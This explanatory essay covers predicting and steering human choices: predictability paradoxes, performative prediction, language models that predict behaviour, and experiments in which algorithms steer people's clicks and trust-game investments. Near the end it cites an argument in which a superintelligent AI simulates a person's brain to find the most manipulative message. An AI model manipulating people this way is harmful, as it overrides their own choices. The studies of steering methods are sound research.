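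Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes that the official and Ben could both calculate enough to finish. They saw no reason to accept this premise. The official has to work out Ben's calculations to predict what Ben will do, and Ben has to work out the official's calculations to learn that prediction. The amount of calculation each needs therefore depends on how much the other does, and perhaps each would have to calculate further than the other, which is impossible.

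Without it, two weaker claims remain. For any particular Ben, there could be a predictor with enough computing power to predict him, and for any particular predictor, there could be a Ben with enough computing power to avoid prediction. Neither claim implies that there could be a Ben whom no predictor could predict. Lewis and Richardson also considered letting Ben postpone his choice until he had finished calculating, however long that took, but replied that if the predictor could do the same, both might calculate forever. On their account, this kind of unpredictability doesn't protect people from a controller that can calculate much further than they can, as long as it keeps its predictions to itself.

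More recent versions of the puzzle don't depend on who can calculate faster. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. Someone feeds in a prediction of which light will come on, and the box turns on the other one. Such a box is easy to build and needs neither intelligence nor free will. Even with unlimited time and computing power, a predictor will fail if it has to feed its prediction into the box before the box acts.

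The difficulty comes from revealing the prediction. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, notes that an intelligence outside the universe could predict the box's behavior correctly, because its prediction would not be an event inside the universe that the box could react to. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, adds that a predictor inside the universe could also have the right answer stored in its memory, but could not reveal it without making it false.

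Philosophers disagree about what this implies. Ismael argues that no predictor inside the universe could know everything needed to settle the future, even if the laws of nature fix every event. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues that the puzzle has no bearing on whether such a universe is predictable. Whichever view is right, a controller cannot tell a working box the truth about what it will do next. Scriven similarly concluded that God can know what we will do only by keeping that knowledge from us or taking away our capacity to be contrary.

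### Whether secrecy rescues the controller

An official who only wanted to predict Ben could keep the prediction secret, but a controller has to act on its predictions, and people can see the conditions it sets. Scriven gives the example of an insurance agent who turns down a driver with a terrible record. The agent never announces a prediction, but the driver realises from the refusal that the agent expects another accident, drives more carefully and proves the agent wrong. Rummens makes the same point about any secret use of knowledge of the future, since a person may discover the prediction through their dealings with the predictor.

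The more often someone acts on predictions about people, the more likely those people are to notice. Scriven imagines a limited war in which one side has secret information that lets it predict the other. Each time that side acts on a prediction, the enemy could notice and change tactics, so Scriven advises it to save the information until it can gain a great deal at once.

The response function therefore needs a second input. Let f(c, b) be what a person does under condition c when they hold belief b about why the controller set it. Anna's responses to the same toll and the same lane might be:

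| What Anna believes about the toll and lane | Anna |
|---|---|
| The town wanted to make cycling safer | Cycles |
| The official wanted to get her out of her car | Drives |

An official with exact prediction would know both rows and which belief Anna would form. If she would realise the lane was meant to steer her, the official could look for another condition, perhaps one whose purpose she wouldn't mind. The argument from prediction to control therefore still holds if we count people's beliefs about the controller as part of their response, but the reachable set may be smaller. In the extreme case, Anna always recognises what the official wants and does something else, so the official could predict her perfectly and still never get the desired outcome.

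Few people are that stubborn, and we would need steering experiments to find out how often people resist. Learning why a condition was set may also make no difference. If Anna had always wanted to cycle but was afraid of the traffic, she would use the lane whatever the official's motive was, so the official would not need to keep it secret.

### What changes when people know the policy

Economists study this kind of situation with a leader-follower, or Stackelberg, model. The leader moves first and cannot take the move back. The followers see it and do what is best for them. To choose a move, the leader works out how the followers would respond to each option and picks the one with the best result for itself.

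For example, suppose the share of commuters who drive is 0.8 − 0.1 × the toll in dollars, and the official wants to raise as much money as possible. Revenue per commuter is the toll multiplied by that share, and it peaks at $1.60 when the toll is $4 and 40 per cent drive. The official never tells anyone to drive or stay at home. This is the original argument, except that the followers now have aims of their own and the model derives the response function from those aims.

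The toll is the same for everyone, so commuters only need to know its price. But when the leader adjusts the conditions to what it observes about each person, people may also respond to the rule it uses. This rule, called a *policy*, determines which condition the leader will set after each possible observation. Suppose the official offers $600 towards an electric bicycle to anyone who drove every day last month, because past records show that such people rarely start cycling without help. Anna already cycles twice a week, but if she learns the rule, she may drive every day for a month to get the money. Her tastes haven't changed and the old records were accurate, but driving every day no longer shows that someone needs help. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued more generally that patterns in past economic data can break down once a government bases its policy on them.

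The official therefore needs to predict how people would respond to whole policies. With three conditions and four kinds of travel record, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 policies. A predictor who knew the response to all 81 could still choose the best one. But a policy may work only while people don't know about it, so publicity can shrink the reachable set. The ceiling on the prosecutor's convictions likewise depended on the judge knowing how the prosecutor had designed his investigation.

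But publicity can also help the leader. The judge is willing to convict only because she knows that the prosecutor must report the full result. If he could secretly replace an unfavourable result with a favourable one, she would have no reason to believe his reports and would acquit everyone. A leader who benefits from people's trust may therefore want them to know its policy and to know that the leader cannot depart from it.

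### Resisting with a coin

Ben can avoid prediction without outthinking the official by tossing a coin each morning, driving on heads and taking the bus on tails. Scriven notes that someone who chooses at random among n options leaves a predictor with only a 1/n chance of being right. Ordinary coins and dice may be predictable in principle, but on the view of physics that Scriven thought best supported, a device that uses quantum events would not be. Lewis and Richardson point out that this tactic is separate from Scriven's main argument. It makes Ben only as unpredictable as the device he uses, but it works even against a predictor with vastly more computing power because he doesn't have to reproduce anyone's calculations.

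If someone randomises, the response function gives the odds of each action instead of a single action. The official can know that Ben has exactly a 50 per cent chance of driving tomorrow and still be unable to choose what he does. Unintended chance events would have the same effect. The official can only choose Ben's odds or set a condition that affects whether he uses the coin. The $30 payment would make Ben stop tossing it, because taking the bus would be worth more to him than any chance of surprising the official. The official could also close the bridge to cars, so that Ben couldn't drive across whatever the coin showed.

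Random choices also matter less to a controller who only cares about totals. If 20 people each toss a fair coin to decide whether to drive, the most likely number of drivers is ten, but exactly ten drive only about 18 per cent of the time. With 1,000 people, the number of drivers falls between 470 and 530 about 95 per cent of the time. The official still can't tell who will drive, but can plan the traffic almost as well as before. Meanwhile, on about half their mornings, each person travels in a way they may not prefer.

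Scriven thought that a contrarian could defy forecasts of odds too. If the predictor announces that Ben will drive on 30 per cent of days, he can subtract that figure from 100 and drive on 70 per cent of them. But if the predictor announces 50 per cent, this rule makes the forecast correct. To defy that forecast as well, Ben would have to make an exception at 50 per cent, so his response would jump at that point.

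### Learning from people while changing them

Machine learning usually assumes that a model's predictions don't affect the data it learns from. Perdomo and several colleagues dropped this assumption in 2020 and called the resulting problem "performative prediction". The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives recommendations on digital platforms as an example of predictions that can make themselves come true, since people may watch something because the platform predicted that they would. Predictions can also make themselves wrong, as traffic forecasts can.

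Let D(θ) be how people behave when a model θ is in use. A *loss* measures how bad the results are, for example by squaring the difference between each forecast and what happened. There are then two ways for a model to count as the best:

- **Stable:** the model has the lowest loss of any model on the behaviour that it produces itself, D(θ).
- **Optimal:** the model has the lowest loss when every model faces the behaviour that it would produce.

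*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) relates this to the 1954 results. If reporting one's true belief is always best under the scoring rule, a forecast is stable exactly when it is self-consistent.

The radio station can find its stable forecast without knowing the formula for the public's reaction. It forecasts 70 per cent on the first day and sees that 42 per cent drive. It then forecasts 42 per cent and sees 53 per cent, forecasts 53 and sees 49, and approaches 50. This works because each error is 0.4 times the size of the one before. If people reacted more strongly, so that the share who drove was 1.1 − 1.2 × forecast, a forecast of 50 per cent would still come true. But a station that started at 60 would see 38, then 64, then 33, with the swings growing each time.

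A stable model can also be a bad one. Suppose a school gives pupils more help when it expects them to do well, so that each pupil's chance of passing equals the school's forecast. If it forecasts 50 per cent for everyone, half of them pass. The forecast looks correct, and nobody could improve on it by studying the results. But if the school had forecast 100 per cent, everyone would have passed and the forecast would have had no error. A forecast of 0 per cent would also have had no error, because everyone would have failed. A forecaster who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer the forecast that leads everyone to pass over the one that leads everyone to fail.

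*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that a stable model can be worse than the optimal one by any amount. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), many methods still aim for stability because it is easier to find and to check. Repeatedly retraining the model is often enough to find a stable model, and under some conditions the stable and optimal models are the same. A controller can check that a model is stable by observing how people behave under that model alone, but knowing that it is optimal requires the response function, which describes how people would behave under every alternative.

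Perdomo's 2025 paper drops the requirement that people's reactions change continuously with the forecast. It proves that a forecaster can always find forecasts that are right on average, both overall and across many chosen groups, without knowing beforehand how people will react. A learning algorithm repeatedly makes forecasts, observes the outcomes and adjusts its rule. For each new forecast, the forecaster then randomly picks one of the rules the algorithm has used. The error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations, so a hundred times as many observations reduce it to about a tenth.

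This is consistent with the earlier result about contrarians because "right on average" is a weak standard. Suppose a version of Ismael's box turns on the green light whenever the announced chance of green is below 50 per cent, and the red light otherwise. A forecaster could announce 49.9 or 50.1 per cent at random. The light would be green half the time, and the average forecast would be 50 per cent. A test that treated such similar forecasts alike would detect almost no error, even though the forecasts would give the listener almost no information about the next colour. Perdomo proves that forecasts can pass all tests of this kind while explaining none of the variation in outcomes, and can even have the highest possible loss. The theorem also assumes that forecasts change only the outcome, not the information the forecaster uses, so it doesn't cover Anna's month of driving to qualify for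 a bicycle.

Perdomo notes that a loss can reward a particular outcome, such as more pupils passing, instead of measuring accuracy. Minimising it then means steering people. How much a forecaster gains from this depends on how far it can move them. In 2022 Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner proposed a measure of this called *performative power*. It is the largest average change in people's behaviour that a firm could cause by changing its predictions or other actions within a given range. If the radio station normally forecasts 50 per cent, it can cut the share of drivers from 50 to 30 per cent by forecasting 100. Provided that nobody switches the other way, this changes what 20 in every 100 commuters do, which gives a performative power of 0.2.

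"Performative Power" shows that a firm with little performative power can do little better than fit its model to people's current behaviour, while a firm with a lot of it can profit by steering people. This power is separate from accuracy. A radio station with no listeners might know exactly how every commuter would react to its forecasts if they heard them, but it would have no performative power.

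## Measuring how well individual choices can be predicted and steered

Predicting people's choices and changing them are different abilities, so they need separate measurements. Psychologists have measured both, mostly by having people make long series of small choices on a computer.

### Predicting the next choice

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, a language model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1, a model with 70 billion parameters, trained further on transcripts of 160 experiments. The transcripts cover about 60,000 people and more than 10 million choices, and each one describes in words what a person saw, chose and received. Centaur assigns a probability to each possible next choice, given the transcript so far.

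They tested Centaur on people whose transcripts they had left out of the training. Their score converts into the geometric average of the probabilities a model gave to the choices people made, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Giving two options equal probability would score 50 per cent. The table compares Centaur with Llama before the extra training, and with models that psychologists designed for particular kinds of experiment.

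| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar kind of experiment, new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines to choose from | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training | 19% | 15% | None |

The rows cannot be compared because the experiments offer different numbers of options. Centaur does best within each row, and it beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments, but its predictions are far from exact. An official with a model this good could predict that Anna will probably cycle, but such predictions would often be wrong.

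Some critics think even these results are narrower than they look. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) argues that Centaur can predict only those patterns of behaviour that remain after someone translates an experiment into text. Binz and colleagues accept that their data leave out experiments that can't be put into words. This would matter to the official, because Anna's choice to use a cycle lane may depend on how close the lorries feel. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, objects that Centaur models behaviour without modelling cognition. That may not matter to a controller that only needs to predict what people will do, not why, at least until it tries a condition unlike any in the data.

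### Predicting a whole course of action

In all of these tests, Centaur was given the person's real choices up to that point. A controller that fixes its conditions in advance doesn't have those choices, so it has to predict the person's response to the first condition, then use that prediction to predict their response to the second, and so on.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) shows how predicting a person's next choice differs from simulating a whole series of choices. Suppose someone plays two slot machines, one of which pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and the rates swap after 50 rounds. A model that always predicts that the person will repeat their last choice will be right on most rounds, and wrong mainly around the time the person switches. But if the same model has to produce the whole series by itself, it will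 keep choosing the first machine even after the swap.

They then had Centaur play by itself. Its choices shifted only weakly after the swap, and in some runs it never switched. Ordinary Llama predicted the next choice less accurately but switched more realistically. The comparison data for this task came from a standard learning model, not people, though people are known to switch within several rounds. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where the rule for sorting cards changes without warning, Centaur made far more errors than people do. It had not been trained on that test.

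The two teams seem to disagree about a third task, in which people choose between two slot machines and know whether they have one choice left or six. People explore more when they have six. Binz and colleagues had Centaur play this task by itself and found that it earned about as much as people did (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that its choices barely depended on how many remained. Both findings could be correct, because Binz and colleagues compared overall earnings and a fitted measure of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how often Centaur picked the better machine at each stage. A simulated person can match people's total earnings while making different choices along the way. That would be enough for a controller interested only in totals, but not for one that needs a particular choice at a particular moment.

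### The ceiling set by people's own inconsistency

Part of the error may come from people rather than from the models. Suppose that, with both the toll and the lane in place, Anna cycles on 70 per cent of days and drives on the rest, for no reason anyone can find. The official's best guess each morning is that she will cycle, and that guess will be wrong on three days in ten. On the scale in the table, an official who knew her odds exactly would score only 54 per cent, and no forecaster could do better on average.

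Centaur's 64 per cent is therefore hard to interpret by itself. If people picked their favourite of two options 84 per cent of the time, a forecaster who knew everyone's exact odds would get the same score. So Centaur could be missing a lot, or it could be close to the limit of what can be predicted because people are inconsistent.

To measure how predictable a person's choices are, researchers can put that person in the same situation twice. If Anna's choices varied independently from day to day, her choices on any two days would match 58 per cent of the time. But repeating a situation is difficult in experiments about learning, because people remember the first round, so the second is no longer the same.

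Oh and Gobet (2026) estimated the limit indirectly in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained fourteen models of very different sizes on Centaur's data. The eight that they could compare most fairly all scored between 58 and 60 per cent on new people in familiar experiments, although the largest had 23 times as many parameters as the smallest. Their rerun of Centaur, five times larger again, fell within the same range. These figures can't be compared with Binz and colleagues' 64 per cent, because the two papers averaged over experiments differently. Each doubling of the training data also helped less than the one before. If neither a bigger model nor data from more people makes much difference, much of the remaining error is plausibly inconsistency in people's choices.

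This is weaker evidence than a repeated test would be. All the models learned from the same transcripts by the same method, and Oh and Gobet acknowledge that the method may miss some structure. The limit also applies only to someone who knows nothing beyond the transcripts. If Anna drives on the days after she has slept badly, an official with her sleep records could predict her better, and her choices would seem less inconsistent. Exact prediction is possible only if facts the controller can find out determine every choice. Otherwise Anna's response function can give only odds for some choices, as Ben's did when he tossed a coin.

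The results were very different for eighteen experiments that were not in the training data. The same eight models ranged from 36 to 45 per cent, and the larger ones were clearly better, with no sign of a ceiling. All eight are small beside today's strongest AI systems, so 45 per cent may not be the limit. A controller is more likely to face this kind of case, because it often wants to know how people would respond to a condition that nobody has tried.

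Oh and Gobet also tested whether these models' predictions depend on the conditions people face, and found that they do. Earlier critics had found that Centaur kept much of its accuracy when they removed the instructions or left only the list of past choices, which suggested that it might only be continuing a pattern. A model that did this would make the same predictions under all conditions, so it could not help anyone choose between them. But when Oh and Gobet blanked out what people had seen and what rewards they had received, the models lost about 76 per cent of what they had learned in training and did worse than chance.

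### Predicting one person from that person's past

Centaur's training data do not follow the same people from one experiment to another, so it learns mainly how people in general behave. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) examined how much knowing the individual improves prediction. They recruited 601 people, who each did up to six tasks. The tasks included learning which slot machine paid best, weighing risks and delays, sorting objects into categories, and dividing money with another person. They trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from that person's choices in another.

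To measure how much a person's own record improved the predictions, the researchers replaced it with a stranger's choices. The correct record helped most with decisions about risk and delay, raising the score from 42 to 45 per cent. It raised the score by about two percentage points for dividing money, one point for slot machines, and less than half a point for categories.

These gains are small, but the test was demanding. With either record, the model also had the person's earlier choices in the new task, which left less for the old task to add. Six short tasks are also a tiny sample of someone's life. A platform or an AI assistant with years of records might learn much more, though this experiment can't show how much.

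The model also made people too similar. In one slot-machine task, performance varied less among its simulated players than among real ones. A controller relying on the model would tend to be most wrong about unusual people such as Ben, who wouldn't cycle under any condition the official could set.

### Steering people between two equal options

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, moved from predicting people's choices to steering them. In their main experiment, a person sees two squares on a screen and clicks one of them, 100 times. After each click, the person learns whether it earned a reward but not whether the other square would have. The controller's goal is to get the person to click one of the squares, the target, as often as possible. Before each click, it secretly assigns a reward to one square, both or neither. It must assign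 exactly 25 rewards to each square over the 100 clicks.

They built the controller in three steps.

1. They trained a neural network to imitate 484 people who had done the task when nobody was adapting the rewards to them.
2. A second network, the controller, practised on the imitation and learned which rewards led it to click the target. Practising on real people would have taken far too long.
3. The controller then faced 157 new people. The imitation network followed each person's clicks and kept a running estimate of what they were likely to do next, which the controller used to place the next rewards.

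These people clicked the target 70 per cent of the time. Since the two squares had equal rewards, one would expect an even split.

The controller did this by putting rewards on the target when the person was likely to click there, and on the other square when the person was unlikely to click it. Rewards on the other square counted towards the required 25, but people rarely collected them. For example, people who tried the other square and got nothing tended to go straight back to the target, so the controller put a reward on the other square immediately after such a failed visit. It also gave many target rewards early on, then spaced them out once the person had settled on the target, which left some to use if the person began choosing the other square more often.

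The same controller got the imitation network to pick the target 76.4 per cent of the time, so the network was easier to steer than the human participants. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the 157 people the controller tried to steer may have differed from the 484 whose behaviour the network had learned. More generally, they note that a controller pushes its subject into situations that were rare in the original data, where the imitation is least reliable. Training could make this worse, because the controller will keep any strategy that works on the imitation, including strategies that exploit its errors and would not work on people.

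Another of their tests supports the idea that the gap came from a mismatch between model and people. They repeated the procedure, replacing the people with a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each square and favours the better one. The controller got 73.8 per cent from the imitation of this algorithm and 73.4 per cent from the algorithm itself. The gap almost disappeared when the imitation had learned from the same kind of learner that the controller would face.

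A controller steers choices less effectively when it has practised on a poor model of the chooser. The controller that had practised on the simple algorithm got only 58.1 per cent from the network that imitated people, while the one that had practised on that network got 76.4 per cent. Measured above 50 per cent, the first controller's effect was less than a third of the second's, although the game and its rules were the same.

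Dezfouli and colleagues ran two further experiments with different kinds of conditions. In one, 139 people saw 350 shapes and had to press a key for the common kind but not for the rare kind. The controller could change only the order of the shapes and could not observe the person. Its ordering raised the average number of mistakes to 11.7, from 9.5 with a random order.

The other experiment was a ten-round game of trust. In each round, a person receives 20 units of money and can invest any part of it. The experimenter triples the investment and passes it to the controller, which decides how much to return. One version of the controller was designed to maximize its own earnings. It returned a lot in the early rounds, which encouraged people to invest more, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. A second version was designed to make the two sides' earnings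 equal. If someone invested 10 units, it received 30 and returned about 10, leaving each side with 20. Both versions moved the results towards their goals, so the same method can also be used with good intentions.

### A competition to steer choices

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced a public competition to compare two ways of designing conditions, using the same task with two options, 100 choices and 25 rewards on each side. "Choice architects" use qualitative principles, such as the idea that first impressions last. "Choice engineers" use a mathematical model that predicts how likely each choice is, and search for the rewards that work best on the model. Entrants had to say which approach they had used. They could submit the same fixed schedule for everyone or a program that adapted the rewards to each person's choices.

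Before the competition, Dan and Loewenstein tried both approaches, the architect's rule of thumb and the engineer's model, on a simulated learner. The rule of thumb, which put all the target's rewards first and all the other option's rewards last, produced 55 per cent target choices. Rewards optimised for that learner produced 64 per cent with a fixed schedule and 70 per cent with an adaptive one. When they optimised the rewards for a different model of learning, the results fell to 53 and 52 per cent respectively, below the rule of thumb.

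The organisers then tested the entries on 3,521 people recruited online. Each person faced one entry and earned a small fixed fee plus a cent for every reward they found. The best results were as follows.

| Entry | Kind of schedule | Target choices |
|---|---|---|
| RaCaS, first version | Adaptive | 70.4% |
| RaCaS, second version | Adaptive | 69.2% |
| Best fixed schedule | Fixed | About 65% |
| RaCaS team's best fixed schedule | Fixed | About 64% |

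*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) reports an average of 69.8 per cent for the two versions of RaCaS, the adaptive program that Shani-Narkiss and Amsalem had entered. It also reports that both versions beat every other entry, fixed or adaptive. The reported lead over the best fixed schedule was around five percentage points, which puts that schedule at about 65 per cent. In *Behind RaCaS*, the team adds that its own best fixed schedule did not differ significantly from the winner of the fixed track.

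RaCaS stands for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick". The designers had noticed that people who tried the task liked to feel they had worked out its logic, so the designers included a pattern to discover. At first, every second click on the target earned a reward, then every third, then every fourth, then every fifth, before rewards became more frequent again. If the person tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they committed to the target again. The program placed most of the other option's rewards at moments when the person was collecting one from the target, or left them until the end.

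The designers count this as a qualitative approach. They started from a hunch about what people like and admit that several details were arbitrary. But Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, conclude from the same competition that choice engineering was the most successful method. *Beyond intuition* (2025), Hebrew University's press release about their work, does not mention RaCaS and credits the most effective schedule to CATIE, a mathematical model that combines several habits people show when they learn from experience.

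The two teams most likely disagree because they are ranking different sets of entries. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues say an earlier version of the organisers' paper covered the fixed track. The schedule based on CATIE probably won that track, and RaCaS did not compete in it. The teams are unlikely to be disagreeing about whether RaCaS counts as engineering, because the original announcement classified entries by the basis of their design, and RaCaS was based on a hunch about regularity, which is a qualitative principle.

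If this is right, a mathematical model produced the best fixed schedule, by a small margin, and an adaptive program without such a model did better still. But RaCaS, unlike the fixed schedules, could respond to each person as they went along. Its lead may be due as much to that as to the appeal of patterns, so the competition does not show that architects beat engineers in general.

RaCaS also got almost exactly the same result as the neural network that Dezfouli and colleagues had trained on human data, about 70 per cent. The two studies tested different people at different times, so the results are not strictly comparable. Still, the network could estimate the probability of every click, while RaCaS relied on a plausible idea about human nature, so steering well in this task evidently does not require near-exact prediction.

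People who faced RaCaS found about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would have found by clicking at random. The few who divided their clicks fairly evenly found 28, and the others found 24.6. They were all trying to earn as much as they could, but the pattern led many of them to miss rewards on the other side.

### Who resists

People who faced RaCaS chose the target an average of 70 times in 100, but some chose it almost every time, and others showed little preference or even favoured the other option.

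In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues examined these differences in two tasks like those Dezfouli and colleagues had used. They fitted neural networks to people's choices, keeping the networks small enough to see how each one worked. They then asked where a network's preference would settle if the same thing kept happening, such as clicking one square and getting nothing. The preference settled slightly on one side under ordinary rewards, but clearly on the other under a steering controller.

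Thirty-six per cent of people were classified as resistant. Before any steering, these people were close to indifferent between the options. More generally, a person's starting tendencies predicted how far the controller moved them, with a correlation of −0.60, which accounts for a little over a third of the variation in how far people moved.

The correlation may partly result from how susceptibility was calculated. If George and colleagues measured it as the change from a person's starting preference, any error in measuring that preference would affect the change in the opposite direction and create a negative correlation by itself. They also describe the effect differently in their two summaries of the work. In one, they describe the controller as reshaping the whole pattern of a person's responses. In the other, they report that in the two-square task only the response to missing a reward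 changed significantly, not the response to receiving one. The narrower description fits what the controllers did, since both worked largely by deciding when people would miss a reward.

People who resist steering can still be predictable. If the finding holds up, a controller could identify in advance who would be hard to move and still be unable to steer them by these means. The 36 per cent figure applies only to the controllers and tasks tested, so it does not estimate how many people could resist every kind of steering. Someone who ignores a pattern of one-cent rewards might respond to a hundred dollars.

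### From two squares to richer environments

The 70 per cent figure is a poor guide to what conditions can achieve in general, because the rules required 25 rewards on each side. Without that requirement, a controller could put every reward on the target. Most people would soon find out which square gave rewards, and the controller would hardly need to predict anything. The organisers imposed the rule to make the problem hard, so their experiments measure what the timing of rewards can do when a controller can't make the target a better option. Governments, employers and platforms can often change what the options are worth, as the official does with the toll.

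In other respects the task is unusually easy for the controller. Nobody arrives with a strong preference for either square. A wrong click costs at most a cent, so people have little reason to think hard. They can't compare notes with anyone else, and they don't know that someone is trying to steer them. Most importantly, they never learn what the other square would have paid. Both RaCaS and the neural network depended on hiding rewards in the square people didn't choose, and this method would fail if people could see what they had missed. Anna, by contrast, can look up the bus fare and ask her neighbours how long the ride takes.

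Results from everyday settings suggest that these differences matter. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a combined analysis of many studies of "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented. The average effect was 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for journals' tendency to publish only successes, compared with 1.16 for their own program, RaCaS. They accept that RaCaS might do less well outside the laboratory, but think better tuning could make it stronger. An average over many kinds of nudge is weak evidence of how well the best one works, or how well a controller works if it adapts to each person, which most of those nudges could not do.

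In a richer environment, the controller can vary prices, information, timing and company as well as rewards, and each new kind of condition may add to the reachable set. But the prediction models were least accurate for unfamiliar experiments, and new combinations of these conditions are unfamiliar by definition. Nobody has yet tested whether the benefit of the extra options outweighs the added uncertainty.

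Even a reliable 70 per cent success rate falls far short of the control described in the argument. Suppose the official needs Anna to make ten particular choices in a row, and can make each one 70 per cent likely whatever she did before. All ten will happen about 3 per cent of the time, whereas direct control would produce all ten every time. Still, 3 per cent is nearly thirty times the rate expected if she chose at random between two options each time, and an official who needed only a majority of the ten would usually get it.

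## Estimating how far ahead a society can be predicted

So far the official has needed to predict only the next commute. A controller who wants to set conditions now to get a particular result in ten years has a much harder task, because each response changes the circumstances of the next one. If Anna cycles to work, she might meet someone at the traffic lights, hear about a job on her own side of the river and stop crossing the bridge. A long forecast has to get every such step right, and a small early mistake may grow into a large one.

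### How small errors grow

A system is *chaotic* if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially, so that two nearly identical starts soon lead to very different results. This can happen even when the system's rules fix exactly what comes next. Because nobody can measure the starting state exactly, any forecast begins with an error, which then grows.

Let δ be the initial error, Δ the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, and λ the rate at which errors grow, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent. After time t the error is δe^(λt). Setting this equal to Δ and solving for t gives the *prediction horizon*, the time after which the forecast is no longer useful:

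t = (1/λ) ln(Δ / δ)

Better instruments make δ smaller, but each tenfold reduction in δ adds only about 2.3/λ to the horizon. In *Predictability*, Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues therefore treat λ as basically determining the horizon, and the two error sizes as having very little effect.

In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger, writing for the research group AI Impacts, worked through the example of a simplified pinball game, in which a ball moves at constant speed on a flat, frictionless board and bounces between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gaps between them, L, are 5 cm. Two balls travel on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart.

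1. The balls hit the curved disk at slightly different points, where the surface faces in slightly different directions. The difference in angle is at least d/R.
2. Each ball leaves the surface at the same angle at which it arrived, so a tilt in the surface turns its path by twice as much. The two paths now diverge by an angle of at least 2d/R.
3. The balls travel at least a distance L to the next disk, by which time they are at least 2Ld/R apart. With these measurements, that is 5d.

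The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If the ball starts 0.1 nanometres (about the width of an atom) from where the forecaster thinks it is, the error after 12 bounces is 5^12 times larger, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the ball could miss a disk that it was forecast to hit in the middle.

Counting time in bounces makes λ equal to ln 5. If the largest tolerable error is 2 cm, the formula gives these horizons:

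| Initial error | Horizon |
|---|---|
| One millimetre | 1.9 bounces |
| One thousandth of a millimetre | 6.2 bounces |
| The width of an atom | 11.9 bounces |
| One millionth of the width of an atom | 20.5 bounces |

Measuring the ball's position to within a millionth of an atom's width would add fewer than nine bounces to the forecast. Physics rules out even this gain, because under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain, which would spoil the forecast after a similar number of bounces. Heninger concludes that no intelligence, however great, could predict this game more than 12 bounces ahead.

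*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) reports that after about ten days, weather simulations are less accurate than historical averages for the same place. The American Economic Association's article *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) notes that five-day forecasts had become as accurate as one-day forecasts were in 1980, a gain of about four days in four decades.

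The formula can't be applied directly to a society. Its exponent describes errors that stay infinitesimally small over an unlimited time, and Boffetta and colleagues devote much of their review to real cases, where neither condition holds. They also assume an observer outside the system, but a controller is usually part of the society it forecasts. It is unclear which parts of social life are chaotic. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) finds some of the clearest evidence in traffic, where flow rates can vary chaotically. The evidence from financial markets is weaker, partly because traders who found a pattern would profit from it until it disappeared.

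### Whether chaos in the brain makes people unpredictable

Heninger extends the argument from pinball to people. Individual nerve cells can behave chaotically, in mathematical models and in experiments on animals such as sea slugs and spiny lobsters. Small networks of nerve cells can too, and in one from guinea pigs, the error in a forecast doubled every five to ten milliseconds. If chaos at each scale amplified small errors into errors at the next scale up, uncertainty about single atoms would soon become uncertainty about what the whole brain does.

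AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that people may be harder to manipulate than many writers on AI assume. A superintelligent AI might try to manipulate someone by simulating that person's brain in detail, testing many messages on the simulation and sending the one that worked best. But where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate simulation physically possible would stop matching the original within about a second. The AI would then have to rely on general rules about how people tend to behave, as human persuaders do.

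It is uncertain whether chaos in individual cells makes the whole brain chaotic. Researchers can record the combined electrical activity of millions of cells through the scalp, but they disagree about whether normal recordings show chaos or only noise. The clear cases of chaos are epileptic seizures. If activity at some intermediate scale isn't chaotic, errors from smaller scales average out, much as the pressure in a tyre stays steady while the air molecules inside move unpredictably. AI Impacts accepts that this may happen in parts of the brain, and calls the claim that all human behaviour is unpredictable clearly false.

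A brain with chaotic activity can also respond reliably. In rabbits, activity in the part of the brain that processes smells is normally chaotic, but when a rabbit meets a smell it has learned, the activity settles into a regular rhythm specific to that smell. RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) describes a computational analysis of how chaos could help brains work out probabilities. If so, chaos may help people reach sensible answers, which are often easy to predict.

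Even if atomic uncertainty reached Anna's decisions, it would matter mainly when she was nearly indifferent. Suppose cycling is worth $6 more to her than driving on an average morning, and unpredictable events in her brain make this difference vary from day to day on a bell curve with a standard deviation of $2. She will cycle on about 99.9 per cent of mornings. If cycling were worth only 50 cents more, she would cycle on about 60 per cent. A controller that can change what the options are worth can therefore make her more predictable, as the official did with Ben by paying him more than the pleasure of defiance was worth to him.

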